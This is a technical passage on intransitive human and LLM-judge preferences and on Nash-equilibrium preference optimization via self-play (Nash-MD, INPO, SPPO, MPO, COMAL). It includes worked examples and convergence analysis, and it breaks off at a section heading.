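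This result is limited because it fixes the size of the panel while the number of responses grows. Under the Luce model, a randomly chosen annotator ranks $y_i$ above $y_j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, which is a Bradley-Terry model with scores $\log\lambda_i$. If the weights differ, a large enough panel would show no cycles among any given set of responses. The cycles in the theorem come from asking too few people, whereas the cycle in the three-answer example would remain however many people the developers asked.

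For lasting disagreement of that kind, Liu and colleagues randomly drew the population shares of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. Real populations are not random draws, so this is only a rough indication of how common such cycles are.

A cycle among some of the responses may also be harmless. Liu and colleagues construct a case in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the vote. A Bradley-Terry model fit to equally many comparisons of each pair also ranks the fourth response first, so a policy that maximizes the reward never gives the other three. Cycles are damaging when there is no Condorcet winner, meaning no response that beats all the others, so the best responses are themselves in a cycle.

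Under the Luce model, Condorcet winners also become rare, but much more slowly. With three annotators, the probability that one exists falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of responses, so a hundred times as many responses makes a winner about a tenth as likely. This again depends on the panel being small and on new responses remaining competitive with the old ones.

### Do cycles occur in practice?

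Most measurements of intransitivity come from language models that act as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare every pair of answers from three models, in both orders, for each instruction in AlpacaEval, a collection of varied requests. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the preferences were intransitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when the three models were similar in quality. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the range was 20.9% to 22.9%, compared with the 25% expected from a judge that chose the winner of each pair at random.

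Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, accounts for some of these cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one choice on more than 96% of instructions when the order of the answers changed. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles on instructions where the order made no difference. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all instructions, they found no majority cycles among 20 models.

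Other studies report rates in a similar range. For long-form answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) gives 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) gives 2% for GPT-4o's labels on the Nectar dataset. It also reports that asking judges to reason before comparing two answers made their judgments more accurate but cycles more common.

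The number of answers matters too, as the Luce model suggests. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four judges compared eight systems' summaries of each of 30 documents, which gives 56 trios of summaries per document. Depending on the judge, between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one cycle, although the typical document had none. On the worst document, 30% of the trios were cycles.

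According to *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), which reviews this literature, weaker judges produce more cycles. The judges in the measurements above date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well produce fewer cycles. A single model can also produce cycles for the same reason a crowd does. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains the cycles in a model's repeated choices as the result of mixing several rankings, each consistent on its own.

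The evidence on people is less direct. Much of it comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Xing found a cyclic component in these votes that is larger than sampling noise can explain, so no set of scores reproduces them exactly. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in 1.8 million votes that votes between versions of the same model are 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry scores predict. Correcting for this barely changes the leaderboard's order.

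*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) examines trios in which model A beats model B and B beats C. The Bradley-Terry ranking kept that order in 77% of trios in one setting and 57% in another. The other trios are not necessarily cycles, because a fitted ranking can contradict a majority even when there is no cycle, as in the five-annotator example.

None of these is a rate of majority cycles among people's preferences between answers to the same prompt, which would matter most for a reward model. Measuring that rate would take many votes on every pair. With ten annotators per pair in the three-answer example, A would fail to win a majority over B 37% of the time, even though 60% of the population prefers A. Finding no cycle in a small sample also wouldn't show that the population has none. The usual tests assume there are no cycles unless the data show otherwise, so they may miss one for lack of data,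 as Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*. Toyoda's alternative requires the data to rule a cycle out, and the simulations use 100 to 900 comparisons of each pair.

Developers who find cycles often treat them as labelling errors. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or gives less weight to labels whose cycles contradict a trusted reward model. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) also assumes that most cycles are noise, but acknowledges that its method may discard valid preferences when a cycle is not noise. In Xing's explanation, which falls between noise and disagreement, annotators may agree on what makes a good answer but notice some differences more easily than others. For example, they may spot a formatting error more easily than a subtle factual one. This uneven attention can make the log-odds inconsistent, so a measured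 cyclic component does not prove that people want different things.

### The reward depends on which pairs annotators compare

When no set of scores fits all the preferences, the fitted reward is a compromise that depends on the mix of comparisons in the data. The table shows the Bradley-Terry scores in the three-answer example when developers leave out one of the pairs, with C's score set to 0.

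| Comparisons in the data | A | B | C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0 | B |
| No B against C | −0.62 | −1.02 | 0 | C |
| No A against C | 1.50 | 1.10 | 0 | A |
| No A against B | −0.62 | 1.10 | 0 | B |

Any of the three answers can score highest, even though nobody's preferences have changed. With one pair missing, the scores fit the remaining data perfectly, so the developers couldn't detect the problem from the fit. For example, without comparisons of B against C, the reward model predicts that 74% of annotators prefer C to B, when only 25% do.

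The same can happen when annotators compare a pair less often than the others, even if they don't omit it. C gets the highest score if they compare B with C less than half as often as each of the other pairs, and A gets the highest score if they compare A with C less than a third as often as each of the others.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Suppose a policy $\pi$ generates both responses in each comparison. With unlimited data, the fitted scores reproduce each response's average win rate against $\pi$, though not necessarily its win rate against any particular response. If the scores cannot reproduce all the preferences, some other policy that generates the same responses in different proportions leads to a different reward. Developers who collect new comparisons after each round of training should therefore expect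 the reward to shift, even if the annotators' preferences stay the same.

### Does a preference model avoid the problem?

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$ and returns $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. Developers can start with a language model prompted to choose between two answers, then train it further on human comparisons. Because a preference model has a separate output for each pair, it can represent cyclic preferences.

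Munos and colleagues also argue that a preference model depends much less on its training distribution than a reward model does. For each pair, the training loss is smallest when the model outputs the true share of people who prefer $y$, however often that pair appears. In the three-answer example, an ideal preference model gives 60%, 75% and 65% for any training mix that includes all three pairs. Estimates for rare pairs are still less accurate. The typical error in the 75% estimate is about 1 percentage point with 1,000 comparisons of B and C, and about 14 points with ten. These errors shrink as data accumulates, unlike the reward model's error.

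The argument fails if a pair is missing from the data. If a preference model is trained without comparisons of B and C, its prediction for that pair depends on how the network generalizes. For language models, nearly every possible pair is missing, and each new policy produces responses that the annotators have never seen. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that limited data and imperfect networks bring back some dependence, and they describe the advantage as a general expectation. Their experiments do not test this advantage, because they compare ways of training the policy and do not vary the preference model's training data.

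### The preference game and its equilibrium

A preference model does not give a response a score that a policy could maximize, because how good a response is depends on what it is up against. Munos and colleagues therefore look for the policy that does best against its most dangerous opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'), \qquad P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

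In the preference game, one player chooses $\pi$ and receives $P(\pi\succ\pi')$, while the other chooses $\pi'$ and receives $1 - P(\pi\succ\pi')$. The payoffs add up to 1, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. The game is symmetric, and either player can secure one half on average by copying the other's policy, so its value is one half. If both players use $\pi^*$, they are at a Nash equilibrium, and no policy beats $\pi^*$ more than half the time.

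Liu and colleagues prove that if there is a Condorcet winner and no pair is tied, the only equilibrium is to give that response every time. In the five-annotator example, the preference game therefore selects $y_3$, which the reward model missed. Without a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium has to mix responses.

To solve the three-answer example, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities of A, B and C in the mixture. All three answers must win equally often against it, since otherwise an opponent could gain by choosing the best of them. A breaks even when its advantage over B offsets its disadvantage against C, so $0.10\,b = 0.15\,c$. B breaks even when $0.25\,c = 0.10\,a$. The probabilities must also sum to 1, which gives $a = 1/2$, $b = 3/10$ and $c = 1/5$. The win rates confirm it:

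- A wins 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.50
- B wins 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.50
- C wins 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.50

By contrast, RLHF favours B, which loses to A in 60% of comparisons, and even the penalized RLHF policy loses to A in 59%. The equilibrium guarantees only that no alternative beats the mixture more than half the time, which doesn't settle whether a mixture serves people better than one fixed answer.

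Munos and colleagues also add a KL penalty for each player, for much the same reasons as in RLHF:

$$P_\beta(\pi\succ\pi') = P(\pi\succ\pi') - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A KL penalty lowers each player's payoff for moving away from the reference and raises the opponent's by the same amount, so the total payoff is still constant. This game has exactly one equilibrium for any positive beta. An equilibrium exists because each player's payoff is concave in that player's own policy. It is unique because, in a constant-sum game, a player's policy from one equilibrium is also a best response to the opponent's policy in any other, and the KL penalty leaves each player with only one best response.

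The equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\big(P(y\succ\pi^*)/\beta\big)$$

This is the RLHF solution with the reward replaced by the probability of beating the policy itself. Since $\pi^*$ appears on both sides, the formula does not give the policy directly, so algorithms such as Nash-MD search for it step by step.

With a reference policy that gives each answer a third of the time, the equilibrium at beta = 0.1 gives A 37%, B 41% and C 22% of the time. At beta = 0.01, it gives them 49%, 32% and 19% of the time, close to the solution without a penalty. These betas are not directly comparable with those in RLHF, because the game's payoffs are probabilities and the Bradley-Terry rewards are log-odds. Even at beta = 0.1, the best single answer against the equilibrium policy, B, wins only 52% of the time.

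## How does self-play find the equilibrium, and does it get there?

To find the equilibrium of the preference game, developers start with a policy and improve it by making it compete against itself. Each improvement is an ordinary reinforcement learning step, but repeating these steps does not always lead to the equilibrium.

### With a fixed opponent, the game is reinforcement learning

Suppose the second player always uses the same policy $\pi'$. The first player's win rate is then

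$$P(\pi\succ\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[P(y\succ\pi')\big]$$

where $P(y\succ\pi')$ is the probability that response $y$ beats a response drawn from $\pi'$. This is an expected reward in which each response's reward is its win rate against the opponent. The opponent's KL penalty is a constant that the first player cannot affect. The best response is therefore the RLHF solution with this reward, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(P(y\succ\pi')/\beta)$.

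In the three-answer example, if the opponent always gives B, the rewards for A, B and C are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.25. If the opponent always gives C, they are 0.35, 0.75 and 0.50. Each of these opponents therefore defines a reward function, even though no single reward function fits the cycle.

Training does not require the exact win rates. Munos and colleagues draw one response $y$ from the policy and another, $y'$, from the opponent, ask the preference model to compare them, and change the policy's parameters in the direction

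$$\nabla\log\pi(y)\left(P(y\succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

This is the REINFORCE algorithm with a comparison in place of a reward model's score. Responses that win more than half the time become more probable, unless the policy already favours them much more than the reference does. Subtracting one half makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update.

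### A small step instead of a best response

The simplest way to use this would be to train a best response to the current policy, make that the new policy and repeat. In the three-answer example without a KL penalty, this replaces a policy that always gives B with one that always gives A, then one that always gives C, and then the one that always gives B again. The policy never gets closer to the equilibrium, which mixes all three answers.

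Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, therefore use a classical method called mirror descent, which limits how far the policy moves at each step. Leaving out the penalty for moving away from the reference for now, the next policy solves

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[P(y\succ\pi_t)\big] - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_t)$$

This is the RLHF objective with two substitutions. The reward is the win rate against the current policy, and the current policy also serves as the reference. The derivation from the first section gives the solution:

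$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\exp\!\big(P(y\succ\pi_t)/\eta\big)$$

A larger $\eta$ means a smaller step. Some papers multiply the win rate by $\eta$ instead of dividing, so their $\eta$ is the inverse of this one. In the three-answer example, if the current policy gives each answer a third of the time, the win rates against it are 0.483 for A, 0.550 for B and 0.467 for C. With $\eta = 0.1$, the next policy gives A 26% of the time, B 51% and C 22%.

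If the game also has a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, the reward for each response falls by $\beta\log(\pi_t(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$, and the step becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\eta}\,\pi_t(y)^{1-\beta/\eta}\exp\!\big(P(y\succ\pi_t)/\eta\big)$$

The new policy starts from a blend of the reference and the current policy. When $\eta = \beta$, the blend contains only the reference, and the new policy is the full best response in the penalized game.

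### Why one model can play both sides

A game with two learners normally requires two networks, but self-play needs only one because the preference game is symmetric. Two players that start with the same policy and follow the same update rule face the same problem at every step and make the same changes, so one network can serve as its own opponent.

Training one player against itself saves memory, which is the practical reason *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives for doing so. It would not work in a game where the players have different roles, such as an attacker and a defender.

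### What the different methods change

IPO, introduced in the first section, takes a single step of this kind because it uses a fixed comparison policy as the opponent. An online version draws both responses from the current policy as it learns. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient of the online version's loss matches that of self-play reinforcement learning, apart from a constant factor and the clipping of extreme values.

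Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, changes the opponent. The policy plays against a blend of itself and the reference:

$$\pi_t^{\mathrm{mix}}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\beta/\eta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\eta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^{\mathrm{mix}}(y)\exp\!\big(P(y\succ\pi_t^{\mathrm{mix}})/\eta\big)$$

Nash-MD differs from penalized mirror descent only in measuring the win rate against the blend. This target changes less from step to step than the current policy does, but sampling from it takes a lot of compute. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of their language model experiments because they estimated that the existing implementation would take around a thousand GPU-hours per configuration.

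Other methods keep the current policy as the opponent and change how the network learns the next policy. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SPO as running reinforcement learning directly with the win rate as the reward. The alternative is to fit the network to the formula for the next policy by regression.

SPPO takes this second approach. Taking logarithms of the mirror-descent step gives $\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = P(y\succ\pi_t)/\eta - \log Z_t$, where $Z_t$ is the normalizing constant. SPPO replaces $\log Z_t$ with $1/(2\eta)$, since a policy wins half the time on average against itself, and minimizes

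$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \frac{P(y\succ\pi_t) - 1/2}{\eta}\right)^2\right]$$

In the first step of the three-answer example, the approximation of 5 is close to the true $\log Z_t$ of 5.07. Estimating $P(y\succ\pi_t)$ is harder, because it requires comparing each response with several others. DNO also repeats a regression at every round, but it uses a cross-entropy loss to fit predicted preferences to actual ones.

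Zhang and colleagues designed INPO to avoid estimating win rates. It works with pairs of responses, for which the normalizing constant cancels, as it does in DPO. Define

$$h_t(\pi; y, y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - \frac{\beta}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')} - \left(1-\frac{\beta}{\eta}\right)\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')}$$

For the correct next policy, this equals the difference between the win rates of $y$ and $y'$ divided by $\eta$. INPO draws both responses from the current policy, has the preference model pick a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, and minimizes

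$$\mathbb{E}_{(y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\big(1/(2\eta) - h_t(\pi; y_w, y_l)\big)^2\Big]$$

The same target, $1/(2\eta)$, works for every pair because the loss averages over repeated comparisons. If the first response wins with probability $p$, the loss for that pair alone is smallest when $h_t = (p - 1/2)/\eta$. No policy can achieve this for all pairs when preferences are cyclic, because $h_t$ is a difference between two scores. The loss over all pairs is smallest when each response's score is its win rate against $\pi_t$ divided by $\eta$. This win rate is an average over opponents, so the cyclic part of the preferences cancels out. The responses must come from the current policy for this to work, so INPO needs new comparisons in every round.

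Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) point out in *COMAL* that most fine-tuning algorithms, including PPO, IPO and REBEL, can compute a step like this. Developers can therefore play the game by running an existing algorithm repeatedly, with a new opponent and a new reference each time.

MNPO, which Nan and colleagues describe as a multiplayer extension, trains the policy against several earlier or different policies at once. If these opponents are fixed, the reward can be the policy's average win rate against them, so each step is still reinforcement learning. But von Neumann's minimax theorem covers only two players, so the two-player guarantees do not automatically carry over.

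### The policy circles the equilibrium

To measure how far a policy is from equilibrium, researchers use the duality gap:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi_1} P(\pi_1\succ\pi) - \min_{\pi_2} P(\pi\succ\pi_2)$$

The first term is the highest win rate any opponent can achieve against $\pi$, and the second is $\pi$'s lowest win rate against any opponent. In a symmetric game, the gap is twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate exceeds one half. If the best answer beats the policy 55% of the time, the gap is 0.10. With a KL penalty, the penalized payoff replaces the win rate in both terms.

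The table shows mirror descent in the three-answer example, starting from equal probabilities, with $\eta = 0.1$ and no KL penalty. The equilibrium is 50% A, 30% B and 20% C.

| Step | A | B | C | Best answer against it | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | B wins 55% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 26% | 51% | 22% | B wins 53% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 29% | 63% | 8% | A wins 55% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 66% | 33% | 1% | A wins 53% | 0.06 |
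| 6 | 90% | 7% | 3% | C wins 62% | 0.24 |
| 8 | 73% | 1% | 26% | C wins 61% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 13% | 2% | 84% | B wins 70% | 0.40 |
| 12 | 1% | 63% | 36% | B wins 59% | 0.18 |
| 14 | 1% | 99% | 0% | A wins 60% | 0.20 |

The policy cycles in the same order as the pure best responses, from B to A to C and back to B, and B's share is higher on the second cycle than on the first. When the policy favours B, A's win rate is high, so A's probability grows. It keeps growing until the policy produces A so often that C starts to win, and by then the policy has overshot the equilibrium.

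A short calculation shows that smaller steps do not solve this. Let $\pi^*$ be an equilibrium that mixes all the responses. It wins exactly half the time against every policy, so substituting the mirror-descent step into the KL divergence gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_t) + \log Z_t - \frac{1}{2\eta}$$

$Z_t$ is the average of $\exp(P(y\succ\pi_t)/\eta)$ under the current policy. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so $\log Z_t$ is at least $1/(2\eta)$, and the divergence from the equilibrium can only grow. A larger $\eta$ makes it grow more slowly.

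If there is a Condorcet winner, however, the equilibrium is to give that response every time. The winner beats the current policy more than half the time, which adds a term that reduces the divergence, so with small enough steps the policy itself converges. Circling is therefore a problem only when the best responses form a cycle, which is the case researchers proposed the preference game to handle.

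Liu and colleagues ran the practical algorithms on a similar game with three answers, in which two of the majorities were 90% and the third was 80%. Repeated IPO and SPPO circled the equilibrium. Repeated DPO jumped between policies that each gave one answer almost every time, because each round of training settled on one answer and the next round's comparisons favoured another. INPO converged, but to the equilibrium of the penalized game. Wang and colleagues report that standard deep reinforcement learning methods also fail to reach the equilibrium in Kuhn poker, a game with only three cards.

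### Why the average converges

The average of all the policies is much harder to beat than the latest one. Over the first 14 policies in the example (steps 0 to 13), the average is 42% A, 31% B and 27% C, and the best answer against it wins only 52% of the time.

The explanation uses regret, which is how much better a learner would have done by choosing one fixed answer throughout. The policy wins half the time against itself in every round. Mirror descent guarantees low average regret, so no fixed answer would have won much more than half the time against the same sequence of policies. An answer's average win rate against the sequence equals its win rate against the average policy, so no answer beats the average policy much more than half the time.

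Zhang and colleagues prove that the duality gap of the average falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds if $\eta$ is proportional to $\sqrt{T}$. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many rounds, each with a smaller step.

The average policy is hard to deploy for a language model because averaging the parameters of several networks does not average their output probabilities. A provider could reproduce the average exactly by keeping every checkpoint and picking one at random for each prompt, but it would have to store and serve all of them. Liu and colleagues know of nobody who has done this. Munos and colleagues tested Nash-EMA, which avoids keeping every checkpoint by using a single network as the opponent, with a moving average of past parameters. This network only approximates the average policy.

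Most research has therefore aimed for last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy itself approaches equilibrium.

### A penalty stops the circling

The KL penalty in the game pulls the policy toward the reference at every step. If the pull is strong enough compared with the step size, it outweighs the outward drift. In the three-answer example with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.2$, the policy spirals inward. After eight steps it gives A 37% of the time, B 40% and C 22%, within a percentage point of the penalized equilibrium.

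Munos and colleagues prove for Nash-MD that, with suitably shrinking steps,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_T) \leq \frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}$$

where $\pi^*_\beta$ is the equilibrium of the penalized game. At $\beta = 0.1$, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.01 would take about 80,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues have a similar bound for INPO, but their constant also depends on how far the policies' probabilities can stray from the reference's. The bound for Nash-MD has no such dependence, which is what the blended opponent gains in theory.

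Liu and colleagues show that INPO's penalized mirror descent also converges at a linear rate if the step size stays constant and small. "Linear" here means that the error shrinks by at least a fixed percentage at every step. At $\beta = 0.1$, their theorem requires $\eta$ to be at least 5.1 and guarantees that the divergence shrinks by about 1% per step, halving roughly every 70 steps. This guarantee has to cover the worst case, and the three-answer example converges much faster with much larger steps.

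The drawback is that the penalized equilibrium can lose to some policies more than half the time. From the definition of the penalized game, the win rate of any policy $\pi$ against it satisfies

$$P(\pi\succ\pi^*_\beta) \leq \tfrac{1}{2} + \beta\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

In the three-answer example, the loss is small. But an opponent that always gives a response with a reference probability of one in a million has a divergence of 13.8, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the bound allows it to win every time. Policies close to the reference can't win much more than half the time, but the bound restricts other policies very little.

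### Moving the reference reaches the original equilibrium

Wang and colleagues' Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) and Liu and colleagues' COMAL remove this limitation in the same way. They solve the penalized game, make the solution the new reference, and solve the game again. If the policy were already at the original equilibrium, the penalty would not pull it away, so the sequence can settle there. Liu and colleagues note that methods in this family have helped train strong game-playing systems.

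The table shows the solution of each successive game in the three-answer example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference that starts with equal probabilities. Percentages are rounded.

| Game | A | B | C | Best answer against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 41% | 22% | B wins 51.7% |
| 2 | 44% | 40% | 16% | A wins 51.6% |
| 3 | 51% | 35% | 15% | A wins 51.3% |
| 4 | 55% | 30% | 16% | C wins 50.8% |

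The solutions still circle, but each is closer to the equilibrium in KL divergence than the one before. Liu and colleagues prove that the divergence never increases and that the sequence converges, but they don't give a rate. They assume that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only equilibrium puts all its probability on that response, so the theorem as stated does not apply. Wang and colleagues prove a linear rate within each penalized game and convergence to the original equilibrium as the number of games grows.

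Developers can't easily tell when a language model has solved one game and is ready for the next. Wang and colleagues updated the reference after a fixed number of iterations. Liu and colleagues updated it when their model stopped improving, after two passes through the training prompts.

Moving the reference also gives up some of the protection that the original penalty provided by keeping the policy near text on which the preference model was reliable. Over many rounds, the policy can drift arbitrarily far from that text, and it approaches an equilibrium that reflects the preference model's errors as well as its accurate judgments. Whether the unpenalized equilibrium is preferable to the penalized one therefore depends on how much developers trust the preference model away from its training data.

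### Looking ahead before stepping

Extragradient methods address the overshooting. They take a trial step from $\pi_t$, measure win rates against the trial policy, then return to $\pi_t$ and take the real step using those win rates. Mirror-prox is the version that uses mirror-descent steps.

In the three-answer example, the trial step from equal probabilities gives A 26%, B 51% and C 22%. Against that policy, A wins slightly more than half the time, although it won less than half against equal probabilities. The real step therefore gives A 41%, B 46% and C 14%. It raises A's probability before B becomes dominant, whereas plain mirror descent lowers it.

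*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) applies the extragradient method to the penalized game. The policy converges at a linear rate without solving a whole game inside each step, but each real step requires two updates.

Tiapkin and colleagues solve a sequence of games, as MPO and COMAL do, but they keep the original reference. Each game has one penalty for moving away from the reference and another for moving away from the previous solution. The second penalty makes each game easier to solve, and because the reference stays fixed, the sequence converges to the penalized equilibrium. Their practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the previous solution with a slowly moving average of the network's parameters.

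The table compares the guarantees when the preferences are known.

| Method | What converges | Equilibrium | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent without a KL penalty | Average policy | Original | Gap falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ |
| Nash-MD | Last policy | Penalized | Divergence falls as $1/T$ |
| INPO | Last policy | Penalized | $1/T$ with shrinking steps, linear with small constant steps |
| EGPO | Last policy | Penalized | Linear |
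| MPO and COMAL | Last policy | Original | Linear within each game, a limit over the sequence |
| Proximal self-play (Tiapkin and colleagues) | Last policy | Penalized | Linear over the sequence if each game is solved exactly |

The convergence rate can also depend on the preferences. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives a version of mirror descent whose last policy converges at a rate that adapts to the structure of the preference function. But developers must know or estimate a measure of that structure and use it to set the step size to get that rate.

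### When the preferences are unknown

All these rates assume that the algorithm can look up any win rate. In practice, somebody has to compare responses, and the current policy determines which ones. If the policy never produces a response, nobody finds out how good that response is.

Suppose the reference in the three-answer example gave A only once in a million samples. The early comparisons would nearly all be between B and C, and training would push the policy toward B. A beats B 60% of the time, but a typical run would need about a million samples to produce an A and compare it with B.

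Nan and colleagues prove that INPO can fail in this way. They construct a game in which, with $n$ comparisons per round over $T$ rounds, the duality gap stays above a fixed constant with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever

$$4n(T+1) \leq \delta\, e^{1/(4\beta)}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the right side is at most 12, so the result doesn't matter in practice. At $\beta = 0.01$, it implies that there could still be a 50% chance of failure after about nine billion comparisons. This is a worst case in which the policy hardly ever samples an important response, but small values of $\beta$ are common.

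Their remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), adds an explorer policy, chosen to produce responses in parts of the game that the data cover poorly. Each new comparison pairs a response from the explorer with one from an earlier version of the main policy. An extra term in the main policy's loss favours responses that policy has recently produced, which keeps the exploration from destabilizing it.

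ENPO removes the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$. A second algorithm, BENPO, keeps total regret to at most a constant multiple of $\log T$, but it relies on additional subroutines that the theory treats as given. For actual language models, Nan and colleagues use a simpler approximation of the explorer. In a preference game, a useful explorer must find responses that would beat the current policy, and these may differ from the responses that are best on average.

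### Solving the game at inference time

The circling matters less if developers solve the game after training. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) leave the model unchanged and draw $N$ responses to each prompt. A preference model compares every pair, which gives a table like the one for the three-answer example. A linear program finds the equilibrium mixture of the $N$ responses, and the system returns a response drawn from that mixture. This method, Best-of-Nash, also works for models that outsiders can use but not retrain.

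Their second algorithm replaces the linear program with mirror descent and a look-ahead step. It returns the average of the policies from all steps, which is easy to compute because each policy is only a list of $N$ probabilities, not a network. Most of the work is in the comparisons, since 50 responses make 1,225 pairs for a single prompt.

Hosseini and colleagues bound the duality gap of Best-of-Nash by $3\varepsilon C$, provided that $N$ is at least $4C\log(2/\varepsilon)$. The term $\varepsilon$ is the preference model's typical error on pairs of responses from the reference. The term $C$ measures how well the reference covers the possible responses, and equals one divided by the reference's probability for its rarest response. If that probability is one in a thousand and the typical error is 0.01, the bound is 30, but the gap can never exceed 1. The bound guarantees nothing for language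 models, because their rarest responses are astronomically unlikely.

A lower bound in the same paper shows that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. If the preference model's errors are concentrated on a rare response, no algorithm, whether it uses a linear program or self-play, can tell whether that response would beat all the others.

### What the theorems assume about the network

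Most of the proofs treat the policy as a table with a separate probability for each response. In a language model, the same parameters determine the probabilities of all responses, so making one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. The exact mirror-descent step may therefore produce a policy that the network cannot represent.

The optimization problem also changes when a network replaces the table. The penalized payoff is a concave function of a player's own probabilities, so gradient ascent on a table can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. The payoff is generally not concave in a network's parameters. Tiapkin and colleagues, who work with parameters, have to assume that the gradient is small only when the policy is close to a best response. They verify this for tables and for a restricted class of parameterizations, but nobody has shown it for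 a transformer.

Their result for plain self-play also requires $\beta$ to be above a threshold that depends on the parameterization. They could not determine whether self-play is really unstable below that threshold or whether the proof is too weak to show otherwise. In their experiments on an artificial game with a neural network policy, the duality gap of every earlier method they tested sometimes rose during training, and online DPO diverged.

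Their proximal version does not need the threshold, but approximation error still affects it. If the network solves each game only to within an error $\varepsilon$, the bound on the final divergence includes a term of $2\varepsilon/\beta^2$. At $\beta = 0.01$, this multiplies the error by 20,000. With randomly sampled comparisons, reaching a duality gap of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the tabular case with one prompt, and $1/\varepsilon^4$ in their more general setting with many prompts. In the general setting, a gap one-tenth the size would take about ten thousand times as many comparisons.

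Actual training runs are much shorter. According to Liu and colleagues, the original INPO experiments ran for three iterations, and their own, which ran for up to 42, were unusually long. In the three-answer example, the policy has not completed one lap after three steps. Any gains from so few iterations can hardly be due to convergence, and a method that circles in theory may do no harm if training stops early.

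Liu and colleagues saw problems in longer runs. A version of IPO without a fixed reference improved fastest at first, then fell behind as its answers grew rapidly longer. INPO held up better but declined after five passes through the prompts. Overfitting or a preference model that favours long answers could produce these results, so neither pattern is clearly the circling that the theory predicts.

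It is also hard to check whether a trained language model is near equilibrium. The duality gap depends on the best possible opponent, and finding that opponent is a full training problem. Researchers instead compare the model with a few others. If one of them beats it 55% of the time, the unpenalized gap is at least 0.10. If none wins more than half the time, a stronger opponent that nobody has trained may still exist.

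## Do preference games beat ordinary methods in experiments?

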